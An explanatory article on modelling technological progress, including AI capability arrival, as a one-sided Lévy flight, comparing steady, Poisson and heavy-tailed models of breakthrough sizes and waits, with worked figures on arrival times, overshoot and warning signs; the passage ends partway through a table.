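# Lévy-flight models of technological breakthroughs and what they change in forecasts

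## What does it mean to model progress as a Lévy flight instead of a steady process?

A random walk is a path made of successive random steps, like the zigzag of a pollen grain in water. A Lévy flight is a random walk in which rare steps are so large that they dominate the total distance. Benoît Mandelbrot named it after the French probabilist Paul Lévy, and the term has spread from mathematics and physics to biology and the social sciences. *Lévy flights in human behavior and cognition* (Baronchelli and Radicchi, 2013) reviews studies that found the pattern in the movements of albatrosses, monkeys and marine predators, in the circulation of banknotes and in bids in online auctions. An animal that forages this way searches one small area for a while, then travels a long way and starts again.

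In a model of technology, the walker's position is the total progress so far, and each step is a breakthrough. Most breakthroughs are small, but occasionally one is worth many years of ordinary work. A forecaster wants to know when the total will first pass a threshold, b, at which some capability exists. That moment is called the first-passage time or, more plainly, the arrival time. One capability forecasters try to date this way is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

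A Lévy-flight model can have extreme values in the sizes of breakthroughs, in the waits between them, or in both. Compared with simpler models that lack these extremes, very unequal sizes make a very early arrival more likely, while very unequal waits make a very late one more likely.

### Baselines: a steady trend, equal steps and a single event

In the invented example used throughout, a capability needs 20 units of progress. Breakthroughs come once a year on average, and each is worth 1 unit on average, so a unit is an average year's progress.

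If progress accumulates at a constant speed λ, it reaches the threshold at time b/λ, which here is 20 years. A deterministic model gives a single date with no spread, and that date can be absurdly precise. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI progress written a month before that date, opens with this example. Acceleration alone does not add any spread. Li and colleagues start from a law in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. With parameter values chosen for illustration, the smooth version of that law still gives a single date, reaching infinity after 16.65 months. They get a distribution of dates only when they replace the smooth curve with separate improvements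 that arrive at random.

The simplest random model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate λ, regardless of how long ago the last one came. If every breakthrough is worth exactly one unit, the capability arrives with the k-th breakthrough, where k = b, and the arrival time is the sum of k independent waits. Each wait is exponentially distributed, with mean 1/λ and variance 1/λ². Means add, so the average arrival time is k/λ. Variances of independent waits also add, so the variance is k/λ² and the standard deviation is √k/λ. Li and colleagues use the same two sums in one of their proofs, with a rate that changes from step to step.

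For the running example, the formulas give a mean arrival time of 20 years with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and a 90% chance of arrival between year 13 and year 28. Arrival within 10 years would require 20 breakthroughs in a period that normally brings 10, and the chance of that is about 1 in 290. The spread is modest because long and short waits largely cancel. With more waits they cancel more fully: if k breakthroughs are needed, the standard deviation is 1/√k of the mean. If the same 20 units came in 2,000 tiny steps arriving 100 times a year, the standard deviation would shrink to about five months. In this sense, a steady trend is a Poisson model with very small, frequent steps. Li and colleagues prove the general version for their accelerating model, where the random arrival time converges on the deterministic one as individual ideas get smaller and more frequent.

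With k = 1, the coarsest grain, the outcome depends on a single event. The rate λ is then a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. The chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), and the median wait is 0.69/λ. A hazard of 2% a year gives a median wait of about 35 years and a mean of 50, with an 18% chance of arrival within the first decade and a 14% chance of no arrival within a century. Because the process is memoryless, the median remaining wait is still about 35 years for someone who has waited 35 years.

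The paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes constant hazard as the simplest model in survival analysis and applies it to AI agents, which fail more often on longer tasks. It shows that under constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a constant hazard, the probability that it has arrived reaches 20% after about a third of the median wait, or about 11 years at a 2% annual hazard.

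| Model | Mean (years) | Standard deviation | Median | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend, 20 units at 1 a year | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 equal Poisson steps, 1 a year | 20 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 0.3% |
| Single event, 5% yearly hazard | 20 | 20 | 13.9 | 39% |
| Single event, 2% yearly hazard | 50 | 50 | 34.7 | 18% |

The 20-step model and the single event at 5% hazard have the same mean arrival time, but their chances of arrival within a decade differ more than a hundredfold. Neither has a heavy tail. So a wide forecast with substantial early probability is not by itself evidence that the forecaster expects giant breakthroughs, because the forecaster may instead think that few steps remain.

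Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a baseline of this sort to study how the prospect of transformative AI would affect interest rates. Maresca assumes that inventing transformative AI requires n technical breakthroughs, with one chance at a breakthrough each month. If n and the monthly chance were known, the distribution of arrival dates would be the month-by-month counterpart of the Poisson sum above. Since neither is known, Maresca draws n from a range, varies the monthly chance, and fits the resulting curve to forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The breakthroughs may differ in difficulty, but each adds exactly one to the count.

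### Heavy tails and the exponent α

Once breakthroughs can differ in size, the most important question is how quickly the very large ones become rare. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, describe heavy tails as extreme events or values that are more common than expected. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) uses the formal definition, under which a quantity X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. In effect, large values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human height with city population: the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

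The usual heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. Above some smallest size m, the chance that a breakthrough exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1 the average size is αm/(α − 1), so keeping the running example's average of 1 unit with α = 1.5 requires m = 1/3. Half of all breakthroughs are then worth less than 0.53 units. A typical breakthrough is smaller than in the equal-step model, and the rare large ones make up the difference.

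About 1 in 164 of these Pareto breakthroughs is worth more than 10 units. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the chance would be 1 in 22,000. The gap widens at higher thresholds because each doubling of the threshold divides the Pareto chance by the same factor, here about 2.8, while the exponential chance shrinks by a larger factor each time. The chance of exceeding 20 units is 1 in 465 under the Pareto distribution and 1 in 485 million under the exponential.

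With heavy tails, a large total also usually comes from one enormous breakthrough, whereas under a bell curve it comes from many that are all somewhat large. Suppose two breakthroughs add up to 20 units, ten times the expected sum. If sizes follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the probability density of an even split, 10 and 10, is about 10^35 times that of a split into 19 and 1. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the 19-and-1 split is about 64 times as likely as the even one.

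Probabilists call this the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for N independent heavy-tailed steps: when X is large, the chance that the sum exceeds X is the same as the chance that the largest step does. For Pareto steps, both are about N(m/X)^α. The effect is milder for less extreme totals. Among 20 Pareto breakthroughs with α = 1.5, the largest averages about 6.6 units by Newman's formula, a third of the expected total. The largest of 20 averages 3.6 units if sizes are exponential and 1 unit if they are equal.

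How far one step can dominate depends on α, and the behaviour changes at 2 and again at 1. (Sources differ in notation: Newman, and Baronchelli and Radicchi, quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger than α by 1. The figures below are all converted to α.)

With α above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies and the sum of many breakthroughs approaches a bell curve around its average. A forecaster interested only in the middle of the distribution could then use a conventional model. But the approximation fails far from the centre, where an unusually early date lies. Vezzani and colleagues point out that the single big jump still governs the extreme tail, because the central limit theorem doesn't reliably describe events that rare.

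When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Newman estimates an α of about 1.3 for the populations of American cities. Averages eventually settle, so "1 unit per breakthrough" still has a meaning, but they do so slowly, and a single new observation can shift them substantially. A standard deviation computed from past data is of little use, since it tends to keep growing as the record gets longer. Metzler, Chechkin and Klafter (2007) explain in *Lévy Statistics and Anomalous Transport* that, under a generalised central limit theorem, the sum of many steps approaches a Lévy stable distribution with power-law tails instead of a bell curve. The bell curve is the limiting case of this family, with an exponent of exactly 2.

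When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite as well. Newman estimates an α of about 0.8 for the severity of wars. Any actual set of wars has a finite average, as Newman says, but that average is no guide to the average of another set, because it depends on whether the set includes an extremely large war. The running example doesn't work for such an α, because breakthroughs can't have an average size of 1 unit if the mean is infinite. The example would have to fix the median or the smallest size instead. If the waits between breakthroughs have an α of 1 or below, the mean wait is also infinite, so breakthroughs have no long-run average rate.

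*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, advises analysts to study the risk of extremes instead of making standard forecasts when α ≤ 1, because the mean cannot be predicted. For α above 1 and up to 2, the law of large numbers works very slowly or fails. The survey considers forecasting feasible only when α is above about 2.5, which is stricter than the textbook condition of finite variance.

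The mean and variance of step size can be infinite only if steps have no upper limit. In *Computer Simulation Study of the Levy Flight Process*, Ghaemi, Zabihinpour and Asgari (2010) simulated a particle on a two-dimensional grid with α = 0.5 and jumps of 1 to 1,500 cells, averaging over 2,000 runs of 10,000 steps. They expected the mean squared distance to grow as the fourth power of time, based on theory for the uncapped flight. Instead it grew in proportion to time, as in ordinary diffusion and as probability theory requires when steps are bounded, independent and have no preferred direction. A particle making identical jumps of 14.59 cells, the average length, spread almost equally fast. Breakthroughs presumably have some upper limit too, and whether it matters depends on where it lies relative to the threshold. A cap of 5 units would change the running example a great deal, while a cap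 of 500 would hardly change it.

### What "Lévy flight" strictly means

Physicists describe a random walker with two distributions, one for the length of each jump and one for the wait before it. Metzler and colleagues define a Lévy flight as the case where the jumps have a power-law tail with an exponent between 0 and 2 and the waits are ordinary, such as the exponential waits of a Poisson process. They illustrate the difference from ordinary Brownian motion with two paths of about 7,000 steps each. The Brownian path fills a compact area, while the Lévy flight, with an exponent of 1.5, forms tight clusters joined by long straight lines. When the jumps are ordinary and the waits have the heavy tail, Metzler and colleagues call the process subdiffusion, because the walker gets stuck for long periods and spreads more slowly than normal. Ghaemi and colleagues make the same distinction and reserve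 "Lévy flight" for long-tailed jumps.

Writers on innovation and behaviour use the term less strictly. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, count the attempts between one record and the next, where a record is an attempt that beats every earlier one at the same task. They find that a few long stretches without a record account for most of the attempts, and compare this to a Lévy flight. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) explicitly identifies its process as a Lévy flight, taking the number of rounds for which one baseline stays in use as the length of a jump. The term is also used loosely for the memory experiments that Baronchelli and Radicchi review, where the heavy tail is in the time between one recalled word and the next.

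The looser usage is mathematically sound because a wait is a step along the time axis, so a series of heavy-tailed waits is a Lévy flight through time. But the two kinds of flight affect forecasts differently. A giant step in progress carries the total over the threshold, while a giant step in time is a long period without progress. The statement that "innovation follows a Lévy flight" therefore has no definite implication for arrival dates unless it is clear whether the long steps are in progress or in time.

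The physical model also needs adjusting for direction. A foraging albatross may turn round, and in the standard symmetric Lévy flight a backward jump is as likely as a forward one. Technical progress seldom reverses, though small reversals do occur. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which shrank to 719 a day later after the discovery of a sign error. Whole capabilities rarely disappear that way, and some measures rule out reversals by definition. Yin and Wang, for example, define the frontier as the best result so far, which can only rise or stay the same.

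The appropriate model is therefore the one-sided Lévy flight, which allows only forward jumps. *Leapover lengths and first passage time statistics for Lévy flights* (Koren, Lomholt and colleagues, 2007) derives arrival times for both one-sided and symmetric flights. In the symmetric flight, the probability density of arrival at time t falls off as t^(−3/2), so slowly that the average arrival time is infinite, because the walker can move in the wrong direction for arbitrarily long. In the one-sided flight, arrival times are narrowly distributed and their average is finite. A technology forecast that uses the better-known symmetric result will include very late dates that come entirely from backward steps that don't happen in reality.

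A Lévy flight can also jump over a point without landing on it, so *First-passage and first-hitting times of Lévy flights and Lévy walks* (Palyulin, Blackburn and colleagues, 2019) treats passing a point and landing on it separately. A capability arrives when progress passes its threshold, even if progress never lands exactly there. The distance by which the last jump exceeds the threshold is called the overshoot, or "leapover" in the physics literature. When the overshoot is large, the breakthrough brings much more than that capability at once.

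The Lévy flight also assumes, disputably, that a long jump takes no more time than a short one, which Vezzani and colleagues call the unphysical element of the model. In research, this would mean that a breakthrough worth ten years of progress needs no more preparation time than a trivial one. Physicists avoid the problem by using the Lévy walk, in which longer jumps take proportionally longer. A forecaster who thinks that great advances usually come at the end of long research programmes should prefer a model closer to the Lévy walk, and should expect fewer sudden, early breakthroughs.

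### Where a heavy tail can enter a forecast

The strict definition requires a heavy tail in the size of breakthroughs, but whether that tail exists can depend on the scale of measurement. In the model of Li and colleagues, each new idea multiplies capability by 1 + H, where H is random, so it adds log(1 + H) on a logarithmic scale. In one case they work through, H follows a Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, and log(1 + H) then follows an exponential distribution. The same ideas are therefore heavy-tailed in raw capability but light-tailed in doublings. Many technologies improve exponentially, and their steady trend is a straight line only on the logarithmic scale. If a unit of progress is one doubling, a breakthrough of 10 units is a thousandfold improvement, so it is a much stronger claim that sizes are heavy-tailed in those units than that they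 are heavy-tailed in raw performance.

If the waiting times between breakthroughs are heavy-tailed, breakthroughs come in bursts separated by long droughts. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time given how long ago the last one was, is no longer constant as it is in a memoryless Poisson process. With Pareto waiting times, it falls the longer a drought lasts, so a field that has gone many years without a breakthrough is less likely to have one next year than a field that has just had one. This can happen even if all breakthroughs are the same size.

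A forecaster's uncertainty about how much progress is still needed can also have a heavy tail, even if the research itself does not. Suppose progress is steady at 1 unit a year, and the forecaster's beliefs about the amount needed follow a Pareto distribution with a median of 20 units and an α of 1. The median arrival is still 20 years away, but there is a 10% chance of more than 100 years and a 1% chance of more than 1,000, and the average is infinite. The forecaster could not detect this tail in any record of past breakthroughs, because the breakthroughs are regular. Better evidence about what the capability requires would shrink it, but a heavy tail in the sizes of breakthroughs would remain however much the forecaster learned.

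Uncertainty about the speed of progress can have the same effect. In the feedback model of Li and colleagues, individual waits are exponential, so none has a heavy tail, and runaway growth is certain as long as one growth exponent is above zero. If a forecaster is unsure of that exponent and gives real weight to values just above zero, the chance of still waiting after t years falls only as 1/t, a power law with α = 1, and the expected wait is infinite.

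## What changes when a few breakthroughs are far larger than the rest?

Suppose the running example keeps its threshold of 20 units, its rate of one breakthrough a year and its average size of 1 unit, but the sizes follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a smallest size of 1/3. Whether real breakthroughs are this unequal is an empirical question.

Since progress never goes backwards, the capability exists by time t if and only if the total at time t exceeds the threshold. Write T for the arrival time and S_n for the combined size of the first n breakthroughs. Then

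P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(exactly n breakthroughs by time t) × P(S_n > b)

where the sum runs over every n. The first factor is the Poisson probability e^(−λt)(λt)^n/n!. With equal steps, the second factor switches from 0 to 1 at n = 20. With Pareto sizes, even one breakthrough has some chance of being enough. Working through the sum numerically gives the following comparison.

| | 20 equal steps | Pareto sizes, α = 1.5 |
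|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 0.00003% | 1.6% |
| Chance within 10 years | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Chance within 20 years | 53% | 32% |
| Median arrival (years) | 19.7 | 23.9 |
| Mean arrival (years) | 20 | 23.8 |
| Standard deviation (years) | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Middle 90% of arrivals | years 13 to 28 | years 10 to 37 |

Very early arrival becomes tens of thousands of times more likely, yet the median arrival date moves about four years later. Both changes come from the rare, very large breakthroughs. A run that gets one early finishes early, while all the other runs progress more slowly than average.

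### One large jump

A single breakthrough exceeds 20 units with probability (1/60)^1.5, or 1 in 465. If breakthroughs form a Poisson process, those above any given size form a slower Poisson process. Breakthroughs above 20 units therefore behave like the single-event model, with a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year and a 1.1% chance that one comes within five years. The chance of arrival in that time is at least 1.1%, because one such breakthrough is enough. With equal steps, arrival would require twenty breakthroughs in a period that averages five, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million.

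The true five-year figure is 1.6% rather than 1.1%, because the largest breakthrough doesn't have to cover all 20 units by itself. Ordinary breakthroughs contribute about 5 units in five years, so a jump of about 15 is usually enough. Replacing 20 with 15 gives 5 × (1/45)^1.5, or 1.7%, which is close to the true figure. Early arrivals in this model therefore typically combine a few years of ordinary progress with one enormous advance.

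This is the single big jump principle at work in a forecast. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, trace the mathematics behind it to Chistyakov's work of 1964, and credit the version that compares the sum with its largest term to Embrechts and Goldie, in *On closure and factorization properties of subexponential and related distributions*. The running example has a random number of breakthroughs instead of a fixed number. The result for that case goes back to Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke (1979), in *Subexponentiality and infinite divisibility*, and for a Poisson process it reads

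P(T ≤ t) ≈ λt × P(one breakthrough > b)

The principle doesn't require a power law. Goldie and Klüppelberg's list of qualifying distributions includes the lognormal, whose moments are all finite. The exponential distribution does not qualify. So a forecaster who doubts that sizes follow a Pareto distribution but accepts a lognormal should still expect the most extreme early arrivals to come from one jump, though such arrivals will be rarer than under a Pareto.

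*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) gives two conditions for how far away the target must be before the one-jump approximation works. Many small steps must be unlikely to reach the target on their own, and the chance of the large jump must barely change when the target moves by as much as the other steps typically fluctuate. The theory first removes any steady drift by centring the steps, which is the same correction as replacing 20 with 15 above. The corrected formula is good at five years. At ten years it gives 6.1% against a true 5.4%, and at twenty years it is useless, because by then ordinary progress is expected to cover the whole distance. The one-jump rule can therefore estimate the early tail of the forecast but not the median.

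It also depends on large breakthroughs taking no longer than small ones. For the Lévy walk, where that assumption fails, Vezzani and colleagues keep the principle but count only the time left after subtracting the jump's duration. The same correction applies to research. Suppose a project starts every year on average, and one that will yield x units takes x/10 years to finish. To finish by year five, a 20-unit breakthrough must begin within the first three years and a 30-unit one within the first two, while anything above 50 units cannot finish in time. The 1.1% chance falls to about 0.3%. If research yields only 4 units per year of preparation, a 20-unit breakthrough takes the full five years and the chance falls to zero.

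### Why the typical run lags the average

In the long run, Pareto sizes with α = 1.5 average 1 unit of progress a year, but part of that comes from breakthroughs so rare that most forecasters will never see one. For a Pareto distribution, breakthroughs larger than x supply a fraction (m/x)^(α−1) of all progress. Those above 20 units supply 13% of it but occur only once in 465 years on average. About 96% of 20-year periods contain none of them, and these periods average 17.4 units instead of 20. Breakthroughs slightly smaller than 20 units are also missing from most periods, so the median total after 20 years is lower still, at about 16.5 units.

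The lag has an exact limiting value. When α is between 1 and 2, the gap between total progress and its average approaches a stable distribution, which is lopsided because all the large jumps go upwards. *The argmin process of random walks, Brownian motion and Lévy processes* (2016) quotes Zolotarev's formula for the chance that such a quantity is positive:

ρ = 1/2 + arctan(β tan(πα/2)) / (πα)

Here β measures the lopsidedness and equals 1 when large jumps go only upwards. For α = 1.5 the formula gives 1/2 − 1/6, or one third, so two runs in three are behind the average at any given time. The running example is already close to that, with 68% of runs still short of 20 units after 20 years. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* gives the simpler version for upward jumps, 1 − 1/α. The imbalance grows quickly as the tail gets heavier, and at α = 1.2 five runs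 in six are behind.

The mean arrival time moves later too, for a slightly different reason. On average, the total at the moment of crossing equals the average size times the average number of breakthroughs used, a result called Wald's identity. So

mean arrival time = (b + average overshoot) / (λ × average size)

In the running example, the breakthrough that crosses the threshold overshoots it by 3.75 units on average. The mean time to reach the threshold is therefore 23.75 years, because it reflects all the progress made, including the part beyond the threshold. The overshoot matters relatively less as the threshold rises, so the average rate does hold in the long run. For 200 units the mean is 211 years, only 6% above the simple estimate, compared with 19% for 20 units.

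Iksanov, Marynych and Meiners (2012), in *Moment convergence of first-passage times in renewal theory*, give the limiting distribution of arrival times, and their result covers breakthroughs that come as a Poisson process. For 1 < α < 2, with one breakthrough a year averaging 1 unit, it amounts to

T ≈ b + m b^(1/α) W

where W is a random quantity that does not depend on the threshold. W has a power-law tail with exponent α on the early side, while on the late side its tail falls off faster than any exponential. The asymmetry matters for forecasts. A giant breakthrough can bring arrival forward by decades, but no single event can push it back by decades, because all that can go wrong is a run of small steps. Heavy-tailed sizes make the running example's late dates later (the 95th percentile moves from year 28 to year 37) without making them open-ended. Only about 1 run in 1,000 takes more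 than 50 years.

The formula also shows that the typical spread of arrival dates, relative to the expected date, falls with distance as b^(1/α − 1), compared with b^(−1/2) for equal steps or any step sizes with finite variance. To halve the relative uncertainty, a goal has to be four times as far away with equal steps, but eight times as far away with α = 1.5, where the exponent is −1/3. In that case the relative standard deviation falls even more slowly, as b^(−1/4), because rare, very early arrivals affect it more. A forecaster who reports a standard deviation will therefore overstate the ordinary range of dates, and the overstatement grows with the distance to the goal.

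These comparisons all hold the average size of a breakthrough fixed, and the conclusion about the median arrival time depends on that choice. If every breakthrough were worth only the median Pareto size, 0.53 units, the capability would need 38 of them and take 38 years on average. Compared with that baseline, the heavy tail makes arrival 14 years earlier. A forecaster who knows the true long-run average pace should therefore move the median later, while one who extrapolates from a typical breakthrough should move it earlier. Real records lie between these cases, since the pace in a typical 20-year record is about 0.83 units a year, which already reflects most of the delay.

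### When the average size is infinite

When α is 1 or less, there is no average pace to lag behind. In *The self-similar dynamics of renewal processes*, Fisher and Talet (2011) find one kind of behaviour for α between 1 and 2, another for the borderline case of exactly 1, and a third for α below 1.

The usual model for the third case is the one-sided stable process, which rises only by jumps and looks the same at every scale. Let S be its position after one unit of time. *Stable distributions* (2011) defines such a positive variable through its Laplace transform, which in the simplest units means that the average of e^(−sS) is e^(−s^α). Because of the scaling, the position after time t has the same distribution as t^(1/α)S, and the distribution of arrival times follows in one line:

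P(T > t) = P(t^(1/α) S ≤ b) = P((b/S)^α ≥ t)

Hence T has the same distribution as (b/S)^α. *Inverse Tempered Stable Subordinators* (2014) attributes the explicit formula for this arrival time, which most others lack, to the same self-similarity. A "subordinator" is a process of this kind that never decreases. The mean of T is b^α/Γ(1 + α), a result restated in *Numerical Computation of First-Passage Times of Increasing Levy Processes* (2009). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

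The arrival time therefore grows more slowly than the threshold. At α = 0.5, doubling the threshold multiplies the arrival time by √2, or about 1.41, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by only 10. If progress follows this model, a forecaster could be badly wrong about how much progress a capability requires and still get the date roughly right.

With α = 0.5, the running example can't keep the same average breakthrough size, so this version keeps the same median, 0.53 units. The smallest possible breakthrough is then 0.13 units. Reaching 20 units takes 8.1 years on average and reaching 40 takes 11.4, which is 1.40 times as long. With α = 1.5, the averages are 23.8 and 45.2 years, so doubling the requirement nearly doubles the wait.

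The whole distribution stretches with the threshold, so its relative spread stays the same. At α = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 76% of the mean for near and distant goals alike. Koren and colleagues show that arrival times at this α follow the right-hand half of a bell curve that peaks at time zero. Arrival is most likely at the very start for any α up to 0.5, and the peak moves to a later date above 0.5. The late tail is thin, as it is for α = 1.5, and at α = 0.5 it falls off as fast as a bell curve's.

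Iksanov and colleagues prove that the stable process approximates well any process with the same tail, including the Poisson one used here. They multiply the arrival time by the chance that one breakthrough exceeds the threshold, and show that the product approaches a Mittag-Leffler distribution, a family that generalises the exponential. Limit laws for counts of this kind go back to Feller (1949), in *Fluctuation theory of recurrent events*. As α approaches zero, the Mittag-Leffler distribution becomes exponential and the forecast reduces to a constant hazard, because everything before the largest breakthrough is negligible. The equal-step model and the single-event model are therefore two ends of one scale of inequality between breakthroughs. In the running example, the breakthrough that crosses the threshold exceeds 20 units on its own in 5% of runs at α = 1.5 and in about 66% at α = 0.5.

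### Overshoot and warning signs

When a few jumps are very large, progress that crosses a threshold seldom lands just past it. For α below 1, the size of the overshoot follows from a theorem of Eugene Dynkin and John Lamperti. *Aging in reversible dynamics of disordered systems. I* (2010) traces the theorem to papers by Dynkin (1955, translated 1961) and Lamperti (1958). *Higher order approximations in arcsine laws for subordinators* (Sera, 2024) describes it as a limit theorem for the process's position just before it crosses a fixed level.

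Let u be that last position as a fraction of the threshold. Its probability density is

(sin(πα)/π) × u^(α−1) × (1 − u)^(−α)

Total progress just before arrival, as a fraction of the threshold, follows the generalised arcsine distribution. Its density is highest near 0 and 1, so the total tends to be either almost nothing or almost everything that is needed. At α = 0.5 the distribution is symmetric, with a 50% chance that progress is below half the threshold just before arrival and a 20% chance that it is below a tenth.

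A corollary in *Dynamics of trap models*, a mathematical treatment of particles that get stuck in random traps, gives the chance that the process jumps clean over a whole interval from a to c. It is the probability that u is below a/c. At α = 0.5 this works out as

P(no stop between a and c) = (2/π) arcsin(√(a/c))

If a is the threshold and c is twice the threshold, the probability is exactly one half that the breakthrough which delivers the capability takes progress to more than double the required level. The probability falls to 10% only when c is about 41 times the threshold. These figures don't depend on the units used to measure progress, because only the ratio of c to a matters.

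By Lamperti's result, the overshoot stays in proportion to the threshold, with a spread that neither vanishes nor grows without limit, only when α is strictly between 0 and 1, where the average breakthrough size is infinite. When the average is finite, *Computing the Yaglom limit of Markov chains with a single exit state* (2024) cites a theorem of Bertoin, van Harn and Steutel under which the overshoot's distribution converges to a fixed one as the threshold rises. In the running example, the median overshoot is about half a unit, or six months of average progress, but a few very large overshoots raise the mean to 3.75 units. For 1 < α < 2, the mean grows with the threshold b as b^(2−α), reaching about 11 units for a threshold of 200.

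The same formula covers warning signs, if a warning sign means an intermediate level of progress that observers would notice. A warning at half the threshold gives no advance notice if a single breakthrough carries progress past both levels. The table below gives the chance of this for warnings at two levels. The first two rows use the stable process and hold for any threshold, while the last row uses the running example, with its threshold of 20 units.

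| Tail exponent | No stop between half the threshold and the threshold | No stop between 90% of the threshold and the threshold | Lands beyond twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| α = 0.8 | 17% | 41% | 17% |
| α = 1.5, b = 20 | 4% | 21% | 3% |

With twenty equal steps, all three chances are zero. Waiting for an early sign before acting is therefore a reasonable policy at α = 1.5, if the sign comes well before the threshold. At α = 0.5, the policy has only about an even chance of working. Moving the warning level closer to the threshold reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a single breakthrough will cross both at once.

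Even at α = 1.5, though, the 4% is an average over all arrivals, most of which take decades. Most arrivals within five years start from below half the threshold, because a single large jump makes them early. Early arrivals, for which a warning would be most valuable, are therefore the least likely to come with one. In this model, a calm record is also weak evidence against a sudden arrival, because breakthroughs come from a memoryless process and their sizes are independent. After ten quiet years, the chance of a 20-unit jump in the next year is still exactly 1 in 465.

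A large overshoot can also deliver several capabilities at once, because a jump to double the threshold reaches every capability in between. Steady progress would reach them one at a time, in order of difficulty, with gaps in which people can adapt. For α below 1, separate forecasts for each capability would be misleading, since several of the dates are likely to coincide.

### Flights that can also go backwards

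Symmetric Lévy flights give quite different forecasts because they can also jump backwards. Their t^(−3/2) law for arrival times follows from a theorem that Erik Sparre Andersen published in *On the fluctuations of sums of random variables* (1953) and a sequel with the same title (1954). The law holds for every value of α, so the chance of still waiting after time t falls only as 1/√t, however unequal breakthroughs are. In the one-sided model, by contrast, α determines the shape of the whole distribution.

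Symmetric flights also overshoot by more. For jumps with tail exponent α, Koren and colleagues find that the overshoot has tail exponent α in the one-sided stable process but only α/2 in the symmetric flight. At α = 1.5, the average jump length is finite, but the symmetric overshoot has exponent 0.75 and an infinite mean. Its chance of landing beyond twice the threshold is 22%, compared with 3% in the running example. *First-passage statistics of random walks* (2025) finds the same divergence for walks that move in separate steps, and checks how the overshoot distribution decays by simulating 10 million flights at α = 1.5.

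Explicit formulas for symmetric stable processes are older than most of this literature. In *Stable Lévy processes, self-similarity and the unit ball*, Kyprianou (2017) credits the one-dimensional formulas to Ray in 1958, Widom in 1961 and Rogozin in 1972, and cites *On the distribution of first hits for the symmetric stable processes* (Blumenthal, Getoor and Ray, 1961) for higher dimensions.

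## What changes when the waits between breakthroughs are heavy-tailed?

Now suppose every breakthrough is worth exactly 1 unit, so the capability needs 20 of them, and only the waits vary. The waits follow the same Pareto distribution that the sizes followed before, with α = 1.5, a minimum of four months and an average of one year. If we start counting just after a breakthrough, the arrival time is the sum of 20 waits, and its mean is 20 years.

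Most sequences of 20 heavy-tailed waits contain no very long one and finish early, so the median arrival is about 16 years, compared with 19.7 for Poisson waits. But arrival takes more than 40 years in 3% to 4% of runs, usually because of one very long wait. With Poisson waits, the chance of taking that long is about 1 in 5,700.

Heavy-tailed waits make the median date earlier if the forecaster holds the average wait fixed, but later if the forecaster holds the typical wait fixed. Fixing the typical wait is more natural for someone who has seen only a short record. Twenty waits of exactly the median length, 0.53 years, would take under 11 years, and the heavy tail adds more than five years to that. The delay becomes huge when α is 1 or less and the average wait is infinite.

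| Waits between 20 equal breakthroughs | Median wait (years) | Median arrival (years) | Chance of taking over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 1 year | 0.69 | 19.7 | 0.02% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5, mean 1 year | 0.53 | 16 | 3–4% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5, infinite mean | 0.53 | about 180 | 86% |

In the last row, the time needed grows as the number of breakthroughs raised to the power 1/α, so twice as many breakthroughs take four times as long. With heavy-tailed sizes at the same α, reaching twice the threshold took only 1.41 times as long.

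The table also assumes that the forecast begins just after a breakthrough. A forecaster who starts at an arbitrary moment is more likely to land in a long wait than a short one, because long waits take up more time. At α = 1.5, waits of more than 20 years make up 0.2% of all waits but 13% of the time. For this forecaster, the chance of no breakthrough in the next 20 years is 8.6%, compared with 1 in 485 million for a Poisson process. The remaining wait has a tail exponent of α − 1, here 0.5, so its mean is infinite even though the average complete wait is one year.

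### A hazard that falls with time

It is convenient to shift the Pareto distribution so that a wait can be arbitrarily short. If time is measured in suitable units, the chance that a wait lasts longer than t is

P(wait > t) = 1/(1 + t)^α

If s units have already passed without a breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least t more is the chance of lasting s + t divided by the chance of lasting s:

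P(at least t more, given s so far) = ((1 + s)/(1 + s + t))^α

For exponential waits the same division gives e^(−λt), and s drops out. Here it stays. The hazard rate is α/(1 + s), so it halves each time 1 + s doubles. Setting the conditional chance to one half gives

median remaining wait = (1 + s)(2^(1/α) − 1)

This grows in a straight line with the time already spent. If the unit is one year, the formulas give the following figures.

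| Years waited so far | Chance of arrival next year, α = 1 | Median remaining years, α = 0.5 | Median remaining years, α = 1 | Median remaining years, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
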